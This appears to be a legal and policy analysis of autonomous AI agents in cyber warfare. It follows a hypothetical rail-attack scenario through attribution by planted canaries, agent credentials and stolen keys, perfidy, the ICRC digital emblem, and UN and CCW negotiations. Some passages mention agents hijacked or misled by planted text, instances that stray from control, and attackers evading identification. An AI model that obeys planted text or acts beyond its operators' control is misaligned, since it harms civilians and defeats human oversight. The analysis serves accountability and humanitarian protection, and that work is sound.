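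If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, a false-match rate of 3.6 percent would produce 360 innocent matches. The rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. Planting a fresh canary twice more would reduce the 360 to fewer than one if the errors were independent, but a session that falsely matches once may well do so again. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate an account, but not enough to accuse its holder. The account may also have been stolen, which is a risk with any evidence from a supplier's logs.

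In the rail example, State B could lawfully plant canaries in a decoy scheduling server. If the supplier was willing to help, State B could use them to identify a volunteer who rented a hosted model. The canaries would not identify State A's cyber command or volunteers who run the model on their own computers, because Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run by such operators from their method.

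### Does any rule require a military agent to identify itself?

State A has a reason not to label its instances, because State B's defenders could block everything that carried the label. But State A's own defenders need to recognise the instances so that they don't attack them. A coded signal that only State A can read would be enough for that.

Some military objects must carry marks. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by external marks that show its nationality. The comparable rule for military aircraft goes back to draft rules of 1923, which never became a treaty but are largely followed by states. In a war between states, only warships may exercise a belligerent's rights at sea, such as stopping and searching merchant vessels, and only military aircraft may exercise such rights in the air, so other crews need to be able to identify them.

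Soldiers have a related duty under Article 44(3) of AP I, which requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack or the preparations for one. State A's officer can do this by wearing her uniform at her desk, although no one in State B will see it. No general rule requires a missile or an artillery shell to show who fired it.

Like a ship, an agent can travel for days and choose where to go. But it has no crew and no rights of its own, and the law of state responsibility is better read as treating it as a tool, which makes it more like a missile. The *Tallinn Manual* also finds no duty to mark websites, internet addresses or other computer facilities that armed forces use. State A therefore breaks no existing rule by releasing unlabelled instances.

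States could agree on a new rule, modelled on the law of naval warfare, that would still allow surprise. By custom, a warship may approach under a false flag if it shows its true colours before it opens fire. An agent could stay hidden while it moved through a network and leave a signed statement when it disabled a server. That would keep State B from suspecting the wrong country, but a state that wanted to deny the operation would leave out the statement.

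### What a valid credential proves

A valid digital signature can mislead investigators about who wrote a piece of software. Some components of Stuxnet carried valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, whose private keys the attackers had apparently stolen. Windows accepted the components because the signatures were valid, but an investigator who treated them as proof of authorship would have wrongly accused the two companies.

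If an instance in State B's cloud presents a valid credential in a company's name, State B can be fairly sure that someone with access to the instance's private key used it, and that whoever controlled the company's key signed the credential. State B would still have to rule out several other explanations before blaming the company:

- an outsider stole one of the keys
- an employee issued the credential without permission
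- the company exists only on paper, and someone registered it to obtain credentials
- the credential is genuine, but someone has since hijacked the instance or misled it with planted text.

Even if State B rules out all of these possibilities, it knows only that the company deployed the instance. It must still prove the company's legal link to State A, which the credential doesn't show unless State A also signed part of the chain.

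The contents of a credential signed by a state also matter. If State A had issued credentials to the volunteers that named the scheduling servers and a start time, State B would have evidence close to written instructions. A credential that only let the volunteers download the software would show support, which is not enough for attribution. A missing credential is very weak evidence of anything, because criminals, armies and careless companies may all release agents without one.

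False credentials could lead states to blame the wrong party. A third state that wanted State B to blame State C could steal a key from State C's defence ministry and let its own agents be caught with it. A stolen key would become more useful as investigators came to trust identifiers more.

### Lawful tricks and perfidy

Using a false credential in war is often legal. AP I permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking the law of armed conflict or abusing the protection that law gives. Armies have long used captured passwords and call signs, and the American and British military manuals accept this. An instance that enters the railway's network with a credential stolen from a State B administrator is probably using the same kind of ruse. AP I does forbid attacking in enemy uniform or under enemy insignia, but an access credential is more like a password than a uniform.

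Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples. Suppose an instance carries a credential in the name of an invented software firm:

| What the instance does with the false civilian credential | Is it perfidy under Article 37? |
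|---|---|
| Copies the train timetable | No, because nobody is killed, injured or captured |
| Disables the scheduling servers, and the trains stop safely | No, for the same reason |
| Changes the signals so that two troop trains collide | Probably, if the deception caused soldiers' deaths |

Perfidy requires the attacker to invite the enemy's trust in a protected status. Merely sending an attack through civilian computers is therefore not perfidy, according to the *Tallinn Manual*.

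It is less clear whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. The manual's experts discussed malware that kills an enemy commander after his pacemaker accepts it as coming from a legitimate medical source. Most thought this would be perfidy, but a minority thought that perfidy requires deceiving a person. The disagreement matters for identifiers because software usually checks them, and a person may never see them. The majority's view is more persuasive, since people set up the check and rely on its result. Under the minority's view, automating a checkpoint would remove the protection that the rule gives the soldiers behind it.

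Misusing the red cross is a separate violation, even if no one is hurt. Article 38 of AP I bans improper use of the emblem and of other protective signs in the treaties. An instance that displayed a forged digital red cross to get past State B's defences would clearly go against the purpose of that ban, but it might not violate the wording, because no treaty yet defines a digital version.

### An emblem for the hospital

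The digital emblem would mark the systems that an attacker must spare, but it would not identify the attacker. The hospital has good reason to mark its systems, while State A has no such reason to mark its instances. The ICRC has studied the idea with research institutions since 2020 and has settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

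The emblem is a signed digital statement that a particular system is protected under IHL. In the IETF's working draft, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), the hospital issues the emblem for its own systems, a state or another competent body authorises the hospital to do so, and anyone planning an operation can check the emblem. The emblem identifies the system by its internet domain name, and the signature is meant to prevent anyone from moving the emblem to another system.

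State A's officer must be able to check the emblem without being detected. If the hospital could see who was checking, State B could use the emblem as an alarm, and the officer would avoid checking it. There must also be no central authority over the emblem's use. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) compares both requirements with the painted emblem, which doesn't reveal who has looked at it and which no international body issues.

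Such a mark is more useful to an agent than ordinary text because the agent can verify its signature. An instance that finds a note identifying a server as a hospital's can't tell who wrote the note. State A could also collect the emblems of all State B's hospitals before the release and exclude those systems from its target list, without revealing that it was planning anything. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that machine-readable signals become more important as cyber operations become more automated.

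In the rail example, the hospital's patient records system could carry the emblem, but the storage that the hospital shares with the railway could not, because Fainchtein and colleagues limit the emblem to services that solely serve protected purposes. Many internal systems also have no domain name, so an instance moving through the cloud might find no emblem on a machine the hospital needs. The absence of an emblem therefore can't be permission to attack. State A would also have to trust State B's authorisation, much as it trusts that State B paints red crosses only on medical buildings.

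### Does the emblem point attackers to their targets?

Anyone who wants to harm hospitals could use their emblems as a list of targets. In Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC responds that people may have had the same fear when states adopted the red cross in 1864, but that marked ambulances turned out to be safer.

Only people nearby can see a painted cross, but someone on another continent could collect every digital emblem in a country without being noticed, because checking for an emblem is undetectable. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that an emblem can make an attack more likely, so they require that its bearer can remove it so that nobody can later tell it was there.

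How much an emblem adds to the danger depends on the system. It gives little away on a hospital's public website, which already identifies the hospital, but a backup server with an anonymous name may be safer without one. The emblem's benefit depends on the attacker. Stéphane Duguin, who heads a Geneva foundation that helps protect humanitarian organisations, told Swissinfo that these organisations face criminals who extort money from anyone and states that oppose their work. An emblem will probably not deter either group much. It is most useful when an armed force means to obey the law but might otherwise hit the hospital by mistake, as in the rail example.

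Because the check is undetectable, the emblem is also less useful as evidence. After an attack, the hospital might prove that its emblem was available that night, but not that State A's instances had read it, because any system that let the hospital record this would make the check detectable. A prosecutor who had to show that the officer knew the server belonged to a hospital would need State A's own logs.

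### A prototype, and years of work ahead

The ICRC and the Swiss university ETH Zurich developed a prototype, which the ICRC presented in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Several national Red Cross societies have tested it, but Swissinfo reports that further testing and refinement will take several years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that who would certify an organisation as humanitarian has not been decided.

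Standardisation has been slow. Ermert's *DIEM* reports that a dispute over how many kinds of organisation should benefit delayed the start of the IETF's working group until July 2025. The group's schedule, in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, called for a final review of the requirements by the end of November 2025, but the requirements document was still a draft in July 2026. The design of the overall system comes after the requirements. ITU-T's *LS on initiation of two new work items on digital emblem* (2026) reports that a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has begun two technical reports.

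Political support is broad but cautious. In October 2024, a conference of states and Red Cross organisations encouraged the ICRC to keep assessing the emblem's "specific purpose and technical feasibility", but did not adopt it. Nearly 160 technology companies then pledged to champion the emblem, according to Rodenhäuser's *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*.

States would still have to add the emblem to the law. They could amend the technical annex to AP I, which already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer. Hospitals' digital systems already have legal protection, and the emblem would only make that protection easier to see.

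### Where identifiers would still help

State A has good reasons to give its instances identifiers that State B can't read. If each instance has its own key and sends signed records to the cyber command, the officer can tell her instances from the volunteers' copies and stop one that strays. The credential can also record who authorised the release, which version of the model was running, its limits and how much the officer had set in advance. Investigators in State A could later use these records to find out whether one of its instances had reached the hospital.

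The records would be less convincing as a defence against State B, because State A could leave some instances off the register and then truthfully report that no registered instance had touched the hospital. Outsiders would need other evidence that the register was complete, such as purchase records for computing power or testimony from the operators. A signed record is still harder to rewrite later than an ordinary log, especially if an independent body holds a digital fingerprint of it from the night of the release.

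Commercial identifiers could help State B narrow its search. State B's cloud might ordinarily contain hundreds of agents that handle billing, maintenance and backups. If their owners had registered them, investigators could confirm with each owner what its agents were doing and concentrate on the rest. They should not rule out a registered agent entirely, because someone may have stolen its key or hijacked it. A cloud company could also admit only agents with credentials from companies it knows. This would stop some of the volunteers' copies, but probably not a military unit that had stolen a valid key.

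Humanitarian organisations are the users most likely to want their agents recognised in a war zone. An agent that searches hospital records for missing people, with the hospitals' permission, may look like an intruder to an army's automated defences. A credential from the ICRC would let those defences check who sent the agent. The digital emblem might eventually do the same, but the current design marks assets with domain names, which an instance that moves between computers may not have. The IETF group is also not creating emblems without a physical counterpart, according to the IETF's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items*. A red cross on an aid worker's vest could arguably count as one. Credentials would have to be short-lived, because an attacker who stole one could use the agent's protected status to enter a hospital's network, and defenders might then stop trusting genuine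 humanitarian agents.

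## What have states said, and what are they negotiating?

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions autonomous software agents, so states must either apply older rules to them or agree on new ones. They are discussing both options in separate forums, one in New York on cyber operations and one in Geneva on autonomous weapons. State A's release of an agent against the rail-scheduling servers is a cyber operation by software that may choose its own targets. It could therefore fall under either forum, but neither has adopted a rule for it.

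| Forum | Subject | How it decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism, New York | States' use of information technology | Consensus | No rule specific to agents |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Lethal autonomous weapons | Consensus | Will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 |
| UN General Assembly | Any subject, including military AI | Vote | Non-binding resolutions |
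| International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent | Humanitarian matters, including IHL | Usually consensus | Non-binding resolution of 2024 on cyber activities in war |

### The 2025 report and its missing sentence

From 2021 to 2025, a UN open-ended working group (OEWG), which every member state could join, discussed security in the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for cyber matters. In its final report, which needed the agreement of all member states, the group repeated that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to the use of ICTs (OEWG, 2025). It also recalled eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour and, according to the research institute IISD, noted that such norms can reduce risks to international peace.

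The report does not explicitly say that IHL applies. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states in July 2026, called this omission "especially regrettable", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

The omission changes little in law, because a working group can't suspend treaties or customary law by leaving out a sentence. The 2025 report also builds on the reports of earlier UN expert groups, the last of which noted in 2021 that IHL applies in armed conflict. The omission matters more in diplomacy, because the new forum has to start from a text that doesn't mention the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

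Some governments oppose such a sentence. Cuba told the July meeting that it could not accept the "automatic applicability" of IHL to cyberspace, which it sees as a step towards militarisation. It fears that states would then equate a cyberattack with a military attack and claim a right of self-defence. Venezuela also rejects automatic application. China did not go as far, but called for "greater prudence" because it considers the legal and technical difficulties unresolved.

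Ireland and Brazil replied that IHL limits suffering in a war whether or not the war is lawful. Brazil added that if recognising IHL legitimised cyber warfare, the existence of IHL would legitimise the use of force in general. These replies answer most of Cuba's objection, because the right of self-defence comes from the UN Charter, and a sentence about IHL would not change the Charter. Cuba also pointed out, more convincingly, that no impartial international body determines where a cyber incident came from.

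### What the published positions add

By October 2026, 37 states had published a national position on how international law applies in cyberspace. The African Union and the EU each issued a common position in 2024. The EU told the July meeting that more than 100 states had stated their views, individually or collectively.

The larger figure depends heavily on the two regional texts, because the African Union has 55 members and the EU has 27. Neither text replaces a national position. The EU calls its text a "non-exhaustive" set of legal elements, and the African Group stressed that each state remains free to set out its own view.

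The African Union considers any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another state's territory unlawful, even if it does no damage. Britain does not recognise a separate rule of sovereignty that would prohibit such access. The difference would matter if State A's instances passed through servers in a country outside the war, because on the African Union's view, merely entering those servers without permission would be a wrong against that country.

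Most of the positions address cyber operations in general and were written before capable agents existed. Estonia is reviewing its 2019 position for the third time, and Italy plans to update the one it published in 2021, so either could add a passage on agents.

The other states' silence is weak evidence of their views. Kiribati sent three people to the July meeting, including the officer who would have to write its national position and who also "must do everything else". Brazil argued that a state's failure to protest cannot be treated as acceptance of a new customary rule. Otherwise, a few well-staffed foreign ministries could create law for everyone by publishing first.

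### July 2026: agents as a threat, not yet as a legal question

The Global Mechanism is the working group's permanent successor. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, it will hold a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years, and run two thematic groups. Its first substantive plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

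Several governments raised AI in the debate on threats, and a few came close to describing autonomous agents. In the United Nations transcript of 21 July, the Netherlands warned that the growing use of "agentic AI" was accelerating cyber threats. Greece mentioned "autonomous cyber tools" and expected the abilities of the most advanced models to become widely available soon. Canada said such models had shown an unprecedented ability to find vulnerabilities autonomously and to orchestrate multi-stage operations. France said AI was making attacks faster and larger but had not yet fundamentally changed their nature.

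When the plenary turned to international law the next day, no state discussed autonomous agents. Delegates spoke about sovereignty, attribution, due diligence and international humanitarian law, but none asked who is responsible for a step that software chose or how much an officer must foresee.

In the ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), legal adviser Noa Schreuer asked states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection against "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities", or whether additional limits are needed. She also asked for practical measures to stop civilian hackers from breaking IHL and to protect civilian data centres that armed forces use. The ICRC spoke last, so no delegation replied in that debate.

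### Proxies and technology companies

States said much more about people who act for governments without belonging to them. France and the Netherlands said the line between state services, criminals and activist hackers is blurring, which lets governments deny involvement. Israel complained that some states secretly direct, control or support such groups, and that others give them a safe haven.

France said that on 13 July the EU had sanctioned members of a Russian cyber network whose activities Russia "either uses or actively tolerates". Use and toleration support different legal claims. A group's operation could count as Russia's own act if Russia instructed or controlled it. If Russia merely tolerated the operation, it could at most have breached the disputed duty of due diligence. Sanctions can cover both situations, but a state claiming reparation must specify which one it alleges.

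Russia rejected the accusations, said that nobody had produced evidence and asked for a rule requiring it. France and Germany answered that they had used the appropriate bilateral channels. Costa Rica recommended practices to help states separate technical, political and legal attribution. Separating them would be useful in this dispute, because Russia is asking for technical evidence while the European states are defending a public accusation.

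Russia and China criticized technology companies. Russia objected to the "militarization of the private sector", meaning that companies sell products worldwide while working for their home country's armed forces. China said that such companies' involvement in armed conflicts makes it harder to distinguish civilians from combatants, and questioned whether that involvement complies with IHL.

Both governments are referring to companies like the contractor in the rail example. Neither proposed a test for when a company's staff lose their protection as civilians.

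France and Britain are also addressing the market for hacking tools through a voluntary initiative, the Pall Mall Process. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, and in the week of the plenary France announced negotiations on guidelines for the industry. Those guidelines might eventually cover a contractor that turns a commercial model into an intrusion tool, but France described them without mentioning agents.

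### Does cyberspace need a new treaty?

Russia wants a convention on international information security and has circulated an outline of one. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, confirms that the Russian delegation particularly emphasized binding agreements. Russia argued that states can observe voluntary rules but can truly implement only treaty obligations. It also cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and had 78 signatories by July, as proof that governments want global treaties on digital matters. China called the Russian outline a very good basis for discussion.

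Iran argued that if existing law had been sufficient, states would not have needed to negotiate the cybercrime convention. This proves less than Iran suggests, because the convention mainly obliges governments to criminalise certain conduct and help one another investigate it. States could need a treaty for that even if the existing rules on how armies may fight were adequate.

The United States opposes any new binding agreement. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 22 July, it will not even support language suggesting that existing obligations are insufficient. It called the discussion of legal gaps a "stalking horse for treaty-making". The day before, it had argued that a treaty is impossible while some members are attacking others. France added that the most eager advocates of a new treaty are breaking existing law.

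These arguments are about trust and don't establish whether the law has gaps. Ireland accepted that there may be gaps in states' shared understanding of the law, but said it was "not evident at this stage" that the law itself had significant gaps. South Korea and Israel also consider existing law sufficient. Ukraine went further and opposed even non-binding new rules.

Some states that want a treaty also accept that IHL applies. Algeria supports a new instrument because the speed of attacks and the difficulty of attribution call for legal certainty, but it also says that IHL applies fully online. Brazil sees no contradiction between applying existing law now and adding specific obligations later. Kiribati and other Pacific states want help understanding the present rules before they negotiate more. Kiribati recalled that three years of cybercrime negotiations had taken up nearly all its delegation's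 capacity without making its networks any safer.

In July, Russia presented its proposed convention as a way to prevent and peacefully resolve conflicts between states. It did not suggest any rules on releasing agents, limiting their targets or keeping them under human control. A state could therefore support the convention without answering most of the questions in the rail example.

### Does a digital agent fit the definition of an autonomous weapon?

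The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group has discussed lethal autonomous weapons there since 2017. The draft text it worked on until 2026 characterises such a weapon, in essence, as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks.

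Whether State A's instances fit this description depends first on whether they select targets. Instances with an open goal select targets, but instances that work from a fixed list of servers probably do not, because people have already chosen the targets.

It is harder to say whether the software is a weapon. An instance that copies a timetable is a spying tool. One that changes the signals so that two troop trains collide does what a bomb could do, and it would be artificial not to call it a weapon just because it is code. An instance that only disables the scheduling servers falls between the two, and states would probably disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the meaning of "attack".

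The word "lethal" may exclude harmful software in any case, because disabling a server isn't normally meant to kill anyone, although people may die as a result. The ICRC's definition fits such software better because it omits the word, but the ICRC treats AI in cyber operations separately.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. In 2022, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by a combination of features, including a lethal payload and the impossibility of stopping the device once it has started. The ban would therefore not cover a software agent that accepts a stop order, even if the agent could disable many hospitals.

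The expert group's draft wording could therefore cover a purely digital agent that chooses its own targets and causes deadly physical harm. There is little sign that the negotiators had such an agent in mind, and the wording would not cover most of the agents an army would use against computer networks.

### How the Geneva talks ended

The CCW's 128 parties met in November 2026 for a review conference that, according to Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, was to run from the 16th to the 20th. It ran over into the morning of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text on future negotiations became weaker during the week:

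1. The first proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing IHL.
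4. During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 a.m., the text spoke of negotiating an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold favours a treaty, and the account of Russia's motives relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But the result is not in dispute. According to the legal news service Jurist, the expert group has a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether to make it binding until the drafting is finished.

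The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a mandate for a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that IHL already governs autonomous technologies. It also referred to an earlier paper in which it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country could have blocked the mandate alone.

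Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Jurist reports that they argued the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests 98 firm supporters. Jurist more cautiously describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty.

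Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was less positive, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked the group only for "elements of an instrument". The group now has to produce the instrument itself, but any party can still prevent it from becoming a treaty or from covering software.

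### Other routes

States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Campaigners and governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks produced too little for them. Each treaty has more than 100 parties, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either. They might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and such a treaty would cover software agents only if its definition included them.

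The UN General Assembly offers another route because it can act by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against and 15 states abstaining. The resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025.

The same month, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirms that international law, including IHL, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in 2026. This work suits agents better than either specialised forum because it is not limited to weapons or cyber security. But the resolutions are not binding, and states have little time to discuss agents because the subject covers everything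 from logistics software to target selection.

The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent has gone further on IHL than the cyber working group did. In October 2024 it adopted a resolution affirming that in armed conflict the rules of IHL protect civilians "including against the risks arising from ICT activities". The conference includes all states party to the Geneva Conventions, so the resolution has unusually broad backing. Nine months later, the working group's final report did not even mention the resolution, as the EU complained at the July plenary.

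The resolution gives political support to existing law. It does not define when disabling a server is an attack, and it contains no rule on autonomy. More detailed guidance may come from a group led by Switzerland, Ghana, Luxembourg and Mexico. The group has discussed IHL and cyber operations with over 100 states and other participants, as part of a wider initiative to strengthen respect for IHL. In July the ICRC asked the Global Mechanism to use the group's forthcoming document.

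### What states have said about agents, and what follows

| | Binding rules for cyber operations | Binding rules for autonomous weapons | On AI in the July cyber debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Opposed for now, prefers voluntary norms | Did not discuss AI in its national statement |
| Russia | In favour | Opposed, considers IHL sufficient | AI increases threats, and its developers work for armed forces |
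| China | In favour | Proposed in 2022 to ban a narrow class | Wants global standards for testing the risks of large models |
| EU and its members | Not a priority | Austria, Belgium and Ireland among the leading supporters | The Netherlands and Greece mentioned agents or autonomous tools |
| Algeria | In favour | Not addressed in the cyber debate | Did not mention AI in its statement on law |

In these statements, no government says how the law applies to an autonomous agent in war. Any more specific account of their positions is an inference from what they have said about related subjects.

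The United States would probably say that existing law governs agents and resist special limits on them, since it opposes new binding rules in both forums and its cyber strategy commits it to adopting agentic AI.

Russia's positions are harder to reconcile. In New York it says that the unique features of digital technology prevent existing law from applying automatically and in full, but in Geneva it says that existing IHL is enough for autonomous weapons. An agent is both digital and autonomous, so Russia could rely on either argument. It might explain the difference by saying that drones and missiles act in the physical world, for which IHL was written, and software does not. That reasoning would call for a new rule for agents, but Russia has not proposed one.

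Ireland sees no clear gap in the law on cyber operations but wants a protocol on autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent if the problem with autonomous weapons is the loss of human control, not the use of computers. That reasoning would also support a rule on human control for software agents, at least when they choose their own targets. Ireland has not said whether it would accept that conclusion.

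Each forum can also treat agents as the other's responsibility. New Zealand and Israel both urged the Global Mechanism not to duplicate other international work on AI. That is sensible for general AI policy, but no other forum is now working on agents that attack computer networks. China, by contrast, said in July that the Mechanism was responsible for dealing with the threats from advanced AI models.

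States will next have an opportunity to discuss the issue when the Mechanism's thematic groups meet, which they are due to do from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026). According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), the first group, led by Australia and Egypt, will cover emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. That is broad enough to include the ICRC's question about autonomy, if a government raises it. The second group, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will work on the basic capacities that states need, which could include the lawyers that Kiribati lacks.
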